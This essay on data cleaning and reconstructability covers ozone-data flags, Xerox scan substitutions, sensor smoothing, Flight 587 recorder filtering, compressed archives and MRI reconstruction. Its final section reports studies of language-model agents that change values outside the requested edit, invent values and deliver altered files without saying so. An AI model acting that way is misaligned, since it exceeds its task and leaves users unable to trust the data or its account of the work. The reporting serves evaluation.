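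HoloClean, the system that Rekatsinas and colleagues built on this principle, was a large improvement. About 90% of its repairs were correct, and it correctly repaired about 76% of the errors. It also gives each repair a probability, so that of 100 repairs rated at 0.6, about 60 should be right. An archive that keeps only the chosen value loses the record of how uncertain the repair was. HoloClean learns what clean data looks like from the values its detector did not flag. If the detector flags every warm spell, the repair model learns only from healthy periods, as an imputer does when a sensor fails in the heat.

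### When an error and a rare event look the same

All of these methods work without knowing the true value. Restat and colleagues observe that if anyone knew it, the data would not need cleaning. Software therefore aims for data that satisfies its rules, and outside experiments nobody can verify how close a repair came to the truth. Published accuracy figures come from datasets where researchers know the right answers, often because they added the errors themselves. These figures measure how well a method handles those errors, which may not resemble the errors in a user's own records.

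More capable software has not removed the problem. According to *Collaborative Large and Small Language Models for Accurate and Scalable Data Repair* (2026), repair methods based on language models typically beat most older ones, but every method compared got worse as the share of errors rose. *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026) notes that the uncertainty scores used to clean training data can be as high for rare but correctly labelled examples as for mislabelled ones.

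*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a tool that removes suspected anomalies before a model learns what is normal. On some datasets the tool has trouble telling normal points from anomalies and can discard valid ones. The paper suggests that if the model then performs better, the discarded points may have been problematic, though a person might need to check them. That check seems essential, because a better score may only mean that the discarded points were hard for the model to learn from, as rare events also are.

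A second source of evidence helps more than a better formula. In *Towards Cross-Modal Error Detection with Tables and Images* (2025), software repaired product tables more accurately when it could also use pictures of the products. It did worse on columns with many rare values. For the vaccine store, the second source could be the door probe or the compressor's power log. The second source has to be independent, so the controller's temperature forecast wouldn't do.

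When there is no second source, it is safest to treat a repair as a guess. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) deals with measurements that software has extracted from scientific papers, where a value can easily end up wrong by a factor of ten. In a test on synthetic data, the software compared several reports of the same quantity, flagged values that seemed to have a slipped decimal point, and moved the point back. This brought 92% of the flagged values to within about 26% of the truth. The other 8% had different errors that looked like a slipped decimal point. The system therefore records each repair as a hypothesis instead of overwriting the raw value. In a check of real data from three papers, about 27% of the values the system had accepted were plausible but defective.

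### The low ozone readings over Antarctica

The best-known story about software discarding a true but unlikely measurement concerns the Antarctic ozone hole. It involved a fixed threshold in a program from the early 1980s, not modern AI. In the popular version, NASA's satellite detected the hole first, but the computer discarded the low readings as errors, and NASA found them only after British scientists had published theirs. In *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Pukelsheim (1990) describes hearing this from fellow statisticians, none of whom could supply any facts, and then reading a similar account in a German newspaper. He wrote to NASA and published the reply from Richard McPeters, who headed the team that processed the ozone data.

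McPeters wrote that the software never threw data away but flagged any ozone value below 180 Dobson units as a possible error. (One unit corresponds to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick.) He argued that this check was reasonable because nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains a deeper limitation. The satellite measured ultraviolet radiation, and the software converted this into an ozone value using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. Total ozone in those profiles ranged from 200 to 650 units, and the software couldn't reliably process a measurement far outside that range, whether or not it flagged the value.

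The team was running about nine months behind, so it processed the data for October 1983 in the middle of 1984. It noticed a sudden increase in flags for low ozone. *Discovering the ozone hole* (Hansen, 2012) reports, from an interview with Pawan Bhartia, that the team first suspected an instrument effect. It then checked the satellite data against the ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The ground station was wrong because its staff had taken the measurements at the wrong wavelengths, and its data for those months later proved impossible to correct. A repair program that trusted outside reference data would have replaced the satellite's correct readings with the station's incorrect value of about 300.

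New data from the South Pole in October 1984 matched the satellite data, and in December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference. Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published their measurements from the Halley Bay station in May 1985, and Bhartia showed the satellite map in Prague that August.

Both men from NASA have an obvious interest in this version, but the conference summary supports them, because the team submitted it five months before Farman's paper appeared. In *What did NASA know?* (2017), Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist who used to tell the popular story himself, blames poor communication more than overconfidence in algorithms. Farman was less forgiving. In an oral history that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he recalls that the software was flagging something like 70% of the October data and that nobody was told.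 The NASA accounts contradict him about the team, but he has a point about people outside it. A flag on each reading doesn't help people who never see the readings, but a monthly count of failures would have alerted them. Farman also gave NASA credit for not deleting the data.

Because NASA had kept the measurements, the team could reprocess them. It created profiles for low ozone by extrapolating linearly from those for 200 and 250 units, then reran the software with them. Bhartia and McPeters concede that these profiles had the wrong shape, which made the first maps somewhat inaccurate, but later maps made with better profiles show the same basic pattern. *Interannual Variability of Total Ozone* (Bowman, 1986) compared the satellite data with ground measurements in Antarctica and found that they agreed well. If the software had replaced each low reading with a typical value and kept nothing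 else, the maps would have shown a healthy ozone layer, and the team would have had no original measurements to reprocess.

### Changed digits in scanned documents

Xerox's office scanners did lose originals. This case didn't involve modern AI either. The cause was a compression method that in effect merged small pieces of an image as duplicates. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* (Kriesel, 2013) explains that the software cut a page into segments, grouped those that looked alike, stored one from each group and reused it in place of the others. If it grouped a small 6 with an 8 and stored the 8, the scan showed an 8 in both places.

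David Kriesel, a computer scientist, came across the problem in July 2013 after scanning a construction plan on which each room was labelled with its floor area. In the scan, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. One machine made the same mistakes every time, while another produced different numbers on each run. He then found a cost table, scanned weeks earlier, in which 65 had become 85. The error was noticeable because the figures in such tables normally ascend. He had switched off text recognition, so the software had altered the image itself rather than misreading the digits and retyping them.

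These errors are hard to notice because the scan looks good. A reader can see that a blurred digit needs checking, but here the wrong digit was sharp, properly aligned and in the right typeface, since it came from elsewhere on the same page. A misspelt word usually stands out, but 65 and 85 are both plausible numbers. Kriesel found the errors only where something else on the page contradicted them, such as the size of a room or the order of a column. A list of medicine doses might contain no such clue.

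Xerox's support staff were as surprised as Kriesel was, although the company's manuals mentioned the risk. On 7 August Rick Dastin, a vice president at Xerox, wrote in *Update on Scanning Issue* that customers would not see the problem at the factory settings. Four days later he withdrew that statement and blamed a software bug. Kriesel's *Xerox scanning issue fully confirmed, indeed software bug* adds that the bug affected every compression mode. According to Kriesel, it was eight years old and present in hundreds of thousands of machines. Xerox (2013) maintained that substitution was unlikely in normal documents and mainly a risk for small, unclear or repeatedly scanned text. Kriesel disagreed because he had seen it happen to small characters that were clearly readable on paper. Nobody knows how many documents contain wrong digits, since counting them would require the paper originals.

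The patches that Xerox began to release on 22 August removed the pattern matching from future scans but couldn't repair old ones. Where the paper is gone, Kriesel argues, nobody can prove which characters stood in the places that the software filled with reused segments, even if every one of them happens to be correct. He concludes that such scans have no legal value, though he calls his own legal analysis amateurish. The loss was avoidable because the image format, JBIG2, also allows a lossless method. This method reuses segments in the same way but stores a small image of how each original differed from its replacement, so a program can restore the page exactly. In March 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archiving.

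## Smoothing and filtering sensor signals

Smoothing reduces noise, but it changes nearly every reading, whereas correction changes only those that software flags as suspect. If a sensor's random errors are independent, averaging five readings cuts their typical size to 1/√5, or about 45%, of what it was. But the same average cuts a real event that lasts one reading to 20% of its height, so smoothing can suppress short events more than it suppresses noise.

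### How an average flattens a short event

A centred five-point moving average replaces the reading *x*ₜ with

*y*ₜ = (*x*ₜ₋₂ + *x*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ + *x*ₜ₊₁ + *x*ₜ₊₂) / 5.

If the temperature rises by *h* above a steady background for *d* readings, and *d* is less than five, the five-reading average rises by at most *hd*/5. With a background of 5.0 °C in the vaccine store, a single reading would have to exceed 20 °C to push the smoothed record above the 8.0 °C limit, and three readings in a row would have to average more than 10.0 °C. The store's three high readings average 9.7 °C, so they do not push the smoothed record above the limit.

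The software must also fill in the two missing readings, and the values it uses affect the smoothed results. The table shows those results when the software carries 5.0 forward and when it draws a straight line across the gap (which gives 6.5 and 8.1).

| Minute | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (°C) | 4.9 | 5.0 | missing | missing | 9.6 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
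| Smoothed after carrying forward | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.90 | 6.96 | 7.84 | 7.88 | 7.88 | 6.98 |
| Smoothed after interpolation | 5.30 | 5.92 | 6.82 | 7.88 | 8.76 | 8.50 | 7.88 | 6.98 |

After carrying forward, the smoothed record peaks at 7.88 and shows no breach. After interpolation, it peaks at 8.76 and shows the breach, although the peak is at minute 30 instead of minute 35. If the software had skipped the blanks and averaged the remaining readings, minute 30 would show 9.7. A log entry that reads only "five-point average" therefore omits how the software handled the blanks, which determined whether the store appears to have broken its limit.

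A centred average needs two readings from the future, so a live controller can't use it. Controllers often use a first-order low-pass filter instead, which blends each new reading with the previous output:

*y*ₜ = *αx*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*y*ₜ₋₁, with *α* between 0 and 1.

A small *α* means heavy smoothing. Engineers often state the filter's time constant *τ* instead, where *α* = 1 − e^(−Δ*t*/*τ*) and Δ*t* is the time between readings. For readings taken every five minutes, an *α* of 0.25 corresponds to a time constant of about 17 minutes.

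With that setting and 5.0 carried forward, the filter turns the three high readings into 6.1, 7.2 and 7.7. The output peaks five minutes late and is still at 6.2 at minute 55, when the store is back to 5.1. A controller that acts on this output never receives a value above the limit.

### When a filter can be undone

Some smoothing is reversible. Anyone who knows *α* can rearrange the low-pass formula to get the input back:

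*x*ₜ = (*y*ₜ − (1 − *α*)*y*ₜ₋₁) / *α*.

The unrounded outputs at minutes 30 and 35 are 6.148 and 7.161. The formula gives (7.161 − 0.75 × 6.148) / 0.25 = 10.2, the original reading. A reviewer who wrongly assumed an *α* of 0.5 would get 8.2, so an archive has to keep the filter's settings along with its output.

The archive also has to keep enough digits. If each stored output is off by up to *δ*, the recovered reading can be off by up to *δ*(2 − *α*)/*α*, which is 7*δ* here. If the archive rounds to one decimal place, *δ* is 0.05 and the stored outputs are 6.1 and 7.2. The formula then gives 10.5 °C with a possible error of 0.35 °C, which still proves a breach. If the archive rounds to whole degrees, the possible error is 3.5 °C, and the recovered reading no longer proves a breach. Electrical noise that enters after the filter is amplified in the same way. Heavier smoothing amplifies both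 errors more, and at an *α* of 0.05 the multiplier is 39.

A moving average is harder to undo. Subtracting one five-point average from the next leaves (*x*ₜ₊₂ − *x*ₜ₋₃)/5, so someone who has five consecutive original readings can work out the rest one at a time, though errors build up along the way. Without those five, there is no unique answer. For example, adding a pattern that repeats every five readings and sums to zero, such as +2, −2, 0, 0, 0, doesn't change the averages, because every five-point window contains one full cycle of it.

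Even a perfect inverse recovers only the values that went into the filter. In the carried-forward series, the values of 5.0 at minutes 20 and 25 are estimates, but nothing in the recovered data marks them as estimates.

Other operations have no inverse. A median filter replaces each reading with the middle value in its window. A seven-point median turns all three of the store's high readings into 5.2, and it would have done the same if the 10.2 had been 100. Discarding samples is also irreversible. If the logger kept one reading every 20 minutes, starting at minute 5, the hour's record would be 5.1, a blank and 5.2.

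A dead band stores a reading only if it differs from the last stored one by more than a set amount. This also loses information, but within a known limit. With a band of 1.0 °C, the archive would keep the 9.6 and drop the 10.2 and 9.4 that follow. A reviewer who knows the setting can tell that the store stayed between 8.6 and 10.6 until the next stored value. In terms of reconstructability, *ε* is 1.0, which is small enough to prove the breach.

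### The rudder data from Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, lost its tail fin and rudder in flight and crashed shortly after taking off from John F. Kennedy Airport in New York. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, needed to establish exactly how the rudder and the pilots' pedals had moved. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, explains why the flight recorder made this difficult.

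One problem was that the recorder stored the rudder's position only twice a second. The recording showed four rudder reversals in its last seconds, but the rudder could move at 39° per second, or 19.5° between samples. At the aircraft's speed of 250 knots, the control system limited the rudder to 9.3° either side of centre, so it could have swung the full 18.6° from one limit to the other between two samples.

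The other problem was that a unit called the system data analog converter digitised and filtered the signals from the position sensors before they reached the recorder. Airbus told the NTSB about the filter during the investigation, and separate studies by Airbus and the NTSB then confirmed that the recorded positions did not match the rudder's actual movement in the critical final seconds. The recorder's sampling rate probably also made the filtering harder to reverse. Reversing a low-pass filter requires its output at every step, and if this one ran faster than twice a second, as it presumably did, the recorder kept only some of those outputs.

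The investigators were surprised because they thought the FAA had dealt with filtering years earlier. In June 1994, after three accidents involving Boeing 767s, the NTSB had asked the FAA to eliminate filtered control-position data on Boeing 757s and 767s and to check other aircraft designs for the same fault. The FAA surveyed eight manufacturers. The NTSB's list of them does not include Airbus. In November 1996 the FAA reported that none of the surveyed aircraft recorded inaccurate, filtered data. It also issued guidance telling manufacturers to identify filtered parameters and show by testing that filtering made no significant difference. In letters of 1998 and 2000, it assured the NTSB that its 1997 recorder rule "precludes the use of a filter". In 2000, the year before the crash, the NTSB closed both recommendations as acceptably resolved.

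At a meeting in October 2002, the FAA called its survey "flawed". Some manufacturers had not fully responded, and the survey had not adequately defined "data filtering", so a company whose converters smoothed every signal could have answered honestly that it didn't filter anything. Airbus said it had understood the requirements differently. That month it reported five filtered parameters on its A310 and A300-600 aircraft, covering the ailerons, rudder, elevator and stabiliser. By November 2003, a new survey that included definitions had identified those two Airbus models and the Boeing 747-400 as the only aircraft recording filtered data.

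The investigators had to estimate what the recorder should have contained. *Group Chairman's Aircraft Performance Study* (O'Callaghan, 2002) describes work that included estimating the actual rudder position from the filtered one. The team also had to check the data against other recordings and flight simulations before relying on it, which delayed the findings.

According to Claims Journal's *NTSB* (2004), the final report attributed the crash to the first officer's unnecessary and excessive pedal inputs, with the rudder system's design and the airline's pilot training as contributing factors. To separate the pilot's part from the aircraft's, investigators had to compare the pedals' movement with the rudder's. Filtering can shift the timing of one recorded parameter relative to another, as the NTSB pointed out in comments summarised in the Federal Register's *Filtered Flight Data* (2008).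 The pedals were not among the five parameters that Airbus listed, so the recorder held a filtered trace of the rudder and an apparently unfiltered trace of the pedals.

### From a ban on filtering to a reconstruction test

In November 2006 the FAA proposed to ban filtering for many of the 88 parameters that flight recorders store. It defined filtering as any change to the original sensor signal other than converting it from analogue to digital, putting it into the recorder's format, or removing frequencies outside the sensor's range. The Air Transport Association, an airline group, counted 46 parameters that the ban would cover. It objected that most had nothing to do with the primary flight controls and that nobody had shown the recorders to be inadequate. It also noted that, apart from Flight 587, the known filtering cases were 14 or 15 years old and involved no injuries.

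The FAA would not treat Flight 587 as an exception, but it changed its mind about the remedy. In its revised proposal of August 2008, it wrote that the problem had been the inability to reconstruct the rudder's movement, not filtering itself. It now proposed to allow filtering if an airline could recover the original signal by a documented, repeatable process. The revised list covered about two dozen parameters, including several the NTSB had asked for, such as altitude and airspeed.

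Manufacturers and airlines raised further objections, and the FAA accepted many of them. The table combines both rounds of comments, as described in the 2008 proposal and the final rule (Federal Register, 2010).

| Objection | Raised by | FAA's response |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical switches produce false on/off signals, which the aircraft has to filter out | Boeing | Took on/off signals off the list |
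| Unfiltered accelerometers mostly record the aircraft's vibration | Airbus, Boeing | Took accelerations off the list |
| Heading and engine thrust must match the pilots' displays, which smooth them for readability | Boeing | Took both off the list |
| Altitude, airspeed and similar values come from computers that combine several sensors and serve other systems too | Airbus, Boeing | Took them off the list |
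| Nobody can reconstruct signals sampled once a second or less | Boeing | Agreed for the examples given, but didn't count that processing as filtering |
| Airbus has already worked out how to reverse its filter | Airbus | Replied that it had never reviewed the method |
| The rule should cover only new aircraft, or those with modified recorder systems | Airbus, Regional Airline Association | Refused, because existing aircraft would go on filtering |

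These are mostly good objections, since an unreadable accelerometer trace would not help an investigator. But the FAA conceded that an "original sensor signal" may come from a system that has already combined several sensors, so for those parameters the test starts from a processed value. A source quoted in Aviation Today (2002) had instead suggested recording the exact signal that the flight-control system acts on and never filtering merely to save space on the recorder. That would show what the system received, but not necessarily what the sensor measured.

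The final rule took effect in April 2010. It lets an operator filter any parameter as long as the recorded value still meets the 1997 accuracy standards, which apply even when the parameter is changing at its maximum attainable rate. Eight parameters can stay filtered even if filtering makes them fail those standards, provided the operator demonstrates "by test and analysis" that the original value can be reconstructed from the recorded data. Otherwise the operator must remove the filter. These eight cover the positions of the main control surfaces, the pilots' control inputs and forces, and the throttle lever. The FAA must find the reconstruction procedure repeatable, and the operator must keep documentation of it.

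This is close to the definition of reconstructability given earlier. The recorded data are *K*, the documented procedure is *R*, and the accuracy standards set *ε*. It is useful because somebody has to work out *R* and test it before a crash. Airbus said it had a working algorithm for Flight 587, but according to the 2008 proposal, the NTSB had never been satisfied with the result or with how long it took to produce.

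The test has limits. The FAA considered reconstruction proven for signals sampled at least four times a second, but the throttle lever, which needs only one sample a second, stayed on the list. Removing the filter is probably the only realistic option for that signal. Reversing a filter also doesn't help with movements that occurred between samples.

The FAA also admitted in 2010 that it didn't know which aircraft models were recording filtered data, so it gave operators until October 2011 to check each aircraft and until April 2014 to fix any problems. It estimated that the checks would cost the whole industry about $310,000. Airbus estimated that changing its A300 and A310 aircraft in the US would cost $26 million to $46 million. The FAA excluded that sum, arguing that the aircraft should have met the 1997 standards all along, but it conceded that the 1997 rule did not specifically prohibit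 filtering. That is hard to reconcile with what it had told the NTSB in 1998 and 2000.

### Compressed archives in industry

Factories and refineries store sensor data in databases called historians, many of which compress the data first. *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses* (Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah, 2004) describes a common method called swinging door compression. The software starts from a stored reading and marks points a set distance *D* above and below it. As readings arrive, it draws a line from each mark, like two doors on hinges, so that all the readings since the start fit between them. When a new reading forces the doors wider than parallel, the software stores the reading before it, discards everything between the two stored readings, and starts again from the newer one. Anyone who later asks for the full series gets values filled in along straight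 lines between the stored readings.

With a *D* of 0.5 °C, the method keeps six of the twelve values in the vaccine store's carried-forward series. It discards the 10.2, which came between stored values of 9.6 at minute 30 and 9.4 at minute 40, so the reconstructed series shows 9.5 instead. The breach is still visible, but its peak is lower. Someone who knows *D* can also work out that a discarded reading was less than 2*D* from the reconstructed line, or 1.0 °C here.

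Real archives may keep far less. Thornhill and colleagues examined 21 series from a chemical company's historian, for which the original readings were gone, and found compression factors of up to 94, meaning the archive had kept about one reading in 94. To measure the damage, they took three uncompressed records of liquid flow from BP, each nearly three hours long with a reading every ten seconds, and compressed them to different degrees.

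Compression reduced the variance and shifted the averages slightly. Even small shifts matter, because engineers look for them when they search for leaks, and tax calculations for offshore oil can depend on daily totals. Two of the three records also began to show signs of non-linearity at a compression factor of 4. Engineers treat such signs as a symptom of a sticking valve, so they could inspect valves that work properly. Compression also made control loops look worse than they were. A good controller should leave little predictable variation in the signal, and the straight lines that compression produces are predictable.

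Thornhill and colleagues suggest using compressed data for such analyses only if the factor is 3 or less, and then with caution. Only five of the 21 industrial series met that standard. The threshold is a rough guide because it rests on three flow records, and it concerns statistics over hours. The vaccine store's highest reading disappeared at a factor of only 2. The straight segments still show that compression took place. The slope is constant along each segment, so a program can count the places where it changes and estimate how many readings the archive kept.

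Storage is much cheaper now, but the practice persists. In *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*, Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025) tested swinging door compression at the oil company Saudi Aramco, mainly on simulated signals. They report that compression shifted the mean by 2.1% and made the standard deviation 8% too low, and that overly aggressive settings missed 35% of brief anomalies. The setting they call conservative, with *D* at 10% of the signal's standard deviation, removed 83% of one signal's readings, a compression factor of nearly 6 and about twice the limit that Thornhill and colleagues suggest. The setting they call moderate removed less, 74%. An auditor should ask for the value of *D*, because a setting's name is a poor guide to how much data it removes.

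### Reconstructed medical images

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies one after another, and software computes the image from these raw measurements, which engineers call k-space. A full set takes a long time to collect, so newer methods collect only part of it and use a neural network to supply the rest. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) state in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* that this makes brain scans four to ten times faster. The shorter scans help patients who can't lie still for long.

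The network's contribution goes into the part of the image that the measurements don't determine. Let *A* be the operation that turns an image *x* into measurements *y*, so that *y* = *Ax* if there is no noise. Any reconstructed image *x̂* splits into two parts:

*x̂* = *A*⁺*Ax̂* + (*I* − *A*⁺*A*)*x̂*.

Here *I* leaves an image unchanged, and *A*⁺ (the pseudo-inverse of *A*) recovers as much of the image as the measurements determine. The second part lies in the null space of *A*, which means that applying *A* to it gives zero, just as the five-point average of +2, −2, 0, 0, 0 is zero.

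Researchers commonly check a reconstruction by computing *Ax̂* and comparing it with *y*. This check can't detect anything the network added or removed in the null space, such as an invented blood vessel or an erased lesion. The null space grows as scans get faster, and *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) warns that reconstructions become more prone to hallucination as scanners collect less data.

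Experiments show both kinds of error. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) pasted small details into brain scans, choosing ones that left almost no trace in the measurements. A standard network then produced nearly the same image as it had without them, so it would have lost the details had they been real. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), Kc, Zeng and colleagues at the FDA reduced the resolution of CT scans by a factor of four and had a network restore them. In one restored image, a single loop of bowel had become two. Another spot showed a plaque-like structure that wasn't in the patient. Both looked like normal anatomy until the researchers compared them with the full-resolution scan.

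Kc and colleagues also built a detector that compares small patches of the two images at different levels of detail. It flagged between 3.7% and 7.5% of patches as possible hallucinations, depending on the network and the type of image. For one network, it flagged almost twice as many patches when the images were sharper than the network's training images. These rates come from one patient's scans and count only possible hallucinations, so they aren't error rates for hospitals. The detector also needs a full scan for comparison, which a hospital won't have if it used the fast method to avoid taking one.

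Standard quality scores offer little protection. A common one, PSNR, depends on the squared error averaged over the whole image. If a lesion takes up a fraction *f* of the brain's volume, and the error inside it is *r* times the error elsewhere, Mai and colleagues show that the score changes by

10 log₁₀(1 + *f*(*r* − 1)) decibels.

A small stroke of 100 mm³ is nearly 6 mm across and visible on a normal scan. In a brain of 1.4 litres, *f* is about 0.00007. Even with *r* at 100, erasing the stroke changes the score by about 0.03 decibels. Under the stated assumptions, this calculation shows that erasing a lesion can leave the score almost unchanged, but it doesn't measure how often networks erase lesions. A map of the network's uncertainty may not help either, because it may show little uncertainty where the network confidently removed a lesion.

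Radiologists could settle the matter by reading the images, but of the 263 studies that Mai and colleagues reviewed, only 18 recorded both a quality score and a radiologist's assessment of the same data. The review found one direct clinical observation of the problem. Two radiologists agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 of 66 pairs of fast and normal scans. In the remaining pair, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was less conspicuous on the fast scan. The fast scan also used thicker slices in slightly different positions, so the network may not have caused the difference. Older software can also introduce errors. For example, one conventional filter for brain scans can create spots that look like tiny haemorrhages.

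An investigator with the k-space data could compute the image again by another method, much as NASA reprocessed its ozone measurements, and see which features depend on the network. It is unclear whether hospitals routinely keep those data, and the signs from research are discouraging. Mai and colleagues note that clinical studies have patients with known disease and radiologists to read the scans, but lack access to the raw data. Public collections such as fastMRI contain raw data, but the review identified none with raw data from patients with acute strokes or haemorrhages. Keeping the k-space data would preserve everything the scanner measured, but there are no original values for the frequencies it skipped. A doctor who doubts a finding that depends on those frequencies would have to scan the patient again.

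## Language-model agents that clean and rewrite data

A filter applies the same formula to every reading, so anyone who knows its settings can work out what it did. But a language-model agent decides file by file what looks wrong and how to fix it. It can also change values it had no reason to touch.

### From inspection to delivery

Suppose a pharmacist gives an agent a month of readings from the vaccine store and asks it to convert the times to a standard format. The agent opens the file and looks at the column names and some of the rows. From these it infers rules, for example that temperatures are numbers and that a vaccine store shouldn't go above 8.0 °C. It makes its changes and checks the result, perhaps by reopening the file and counting the rows. Then it delivers the new version with a short message. Zhou and colleagues note that researchers have built and fully studied relatively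 few agents of this kind.

The agent can change data by writing a program or by generating the new values directly, which may mean regenerating the whole file. A program changes only the cells it addresses. A wrong rule in the program damages every row it matches, but a reviewer can read the rule in the code and rerun it on the original file.

Regenerating the file leaves no such rule to read. The model produces the output piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation, so a value that should stay the same is still a new prediction. If the model miscopies each value with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a file of *n* values contains at least one error is

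1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A month of five-minute readings has 8,640 values. If an agent rewriting them got one value in 10,000 wrong, a rate made up for illustration, the chance of at least one error would be 58%. An error could turn a 9.6 into a 6.6 and remove a breach from the record. The wrong value would look as normal as the digits that Xerox's scanners substituted.

*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) compared ways of editing software configuration files on 83 tasks, with five attempts at each. When a cheap model rewrote the full file, 97.6% of its attempts included changes outside the requested edit, because it rearranged the whole file. Anthropic's Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, rewrote the file faithfully 97.6% of the time, which still leaves about 10 faulty files in 415. In another method, the model only proposed which field to change, and ordinary code made the edit. This was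 the only method whose results didn't depend on which model was used.

Rewriting prose can also add values. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested models, many of them small, that rewrote patients' accounts of their symptoms before answering medical questions. Some rewrites gave the patient's age in years when the account hadn't. Depending on the model, between 5% and 39% of the rewrites examined contained invented values. The models imputed these values without being asked, and a doctor who has only the rewritten text can't tell an invented age from one the patient gave.

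The agent's final check often misses such changes because it tests whether the file works, not whether the values are still right. In *DocOps* (2026), a test of agents that edit office documents, agents most often failed by accepting plausible-looking output without checking its meaning. They also damaged formulas while making local edits. If an agent replaces a formula with its current result, the number stays the same but the file no longer shows where it came from. *PatchWrite* (2026) studied repairs to AI-drafted manuscripts and found damage in a line where the researchers had planted no fault, even though every repaired file compiled.

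A separate checker can make an agent's work worse. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) added a verifier to agents working on spreadsheets. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 87.9% of the tasks without it and 81.1% with it. In one task, the verifier rejected a spreadsheet containing cells meant to be blank. An agent would have to fill in the vaccine store's two missing readings to pass a verifier like that.

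### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much damage builds up when a model edits the same document repeatedly. Scoring a complicated edit usually requires someone to write a correct version for comparison. The researchers avoided this by using reversible edits. In one task, a model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by expense type, then merges them back into one file in date order in a new session. If *s* is the original document and *ŝ* is what comes back, a perfect model gives a similarity sim(*s*, *ŝ*) of 1.

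Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. For each field, the researchers wrote software that extracts the content of a document and compares two versions of it. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't lower it. Nineteen models each made ten round trips, or 20 edits. The table gives average scores out of 100 for some of them, and the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

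| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three strongest models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. The best model met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields.

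About 80% of the total damage came in sudden drops. A model would return a document nearly intact several times and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one round trip. The assumption of independent errors in the formula above is therefore too simple for real files, and finding nothing wrong in the first few edits reveals little about the later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two edits but ended at 48 and 64, respectively.

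Weaker models damaged documents mostly by deleting content, while the strongest ones mostly kept the content but introduced errors into it. These errors are harder to find than deletions, because a row count reveals a missing row but not a changed amount. Having another model compare the versions may not help much. When GPT 5.4 and other general-purpose methods judged the similarity of two documents, their scores explained at most a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores.

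When Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading files, writing them and running code, all four did worse than without the tools, by 6 points on average and by 3 for GPT 5.4. One reason is that the models often wrote out whole files instead of editing them with code, which should cause less damage. GPT 5.4 relied on code alone for 45% of its edits, and GPT 4.1 for 10%. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Much routine data cleaning consists of such tasks, so these results are weak evidence about an agent that only has to reformat dates.

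Laban and colleagues also note that their method works only for edits that can be reversed, and that it favours documents that software can parse. They think real work would probably cause more damage, because documents are longer and instructions less complete. GPT 5.4's final score fell from 91 with documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) to 60 with documents of 10,000. In a May 2026 follow-up, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers call the benchmark a stress test and point out that their tools were not of production quality. They add that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and human oversight. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems, and the follow-up gives no measurements of them.

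DELEGATE-52 has two gaps as evidence about silent alteration. Some of its tasks require a model to transform the values themselves, for example by converting amounts to euros and back, so some of the damage is to values the model was supposed to change. Laban and colleagues also scored only the documents, so although they call the corruption silent, their results don't show how often a model would have told the user about a change.

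The scores also date quickly. GPT 4o scored 14.7 and GPT 5.4 scored 71.5, though the two models are only 16 months apart. Sonnet 5's results on configuration files suggest that newer models are much better at leaving things alone, though not every new model is. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measured how much more code models changed than a fix required, and found that GPT-5.5 made about four times as many unnecessary changes as Claude Opus 4.7. A more explicit prompt cut GPT-5.5's unnecessary changes by almost half without reducing the share of correct fixes. *WordInferBench* (2026) found that agents editing Word documents still changed text and formatting outside the part they were supposed to edit.

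### Cleaning without a correct copy

DELEGATE-52 starts from a document that counts as correct, whereas data cleaning starts from a file with errors and usually no correct copy to compare it with. Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, tested this situation with three datasets: credit applications, patient records and radiation sensor readings. The study added about 30 known errors to each, including missing values, impossible numbers and duplicate rows. It also added five unusual but valid values that the software was supposed to preserve.

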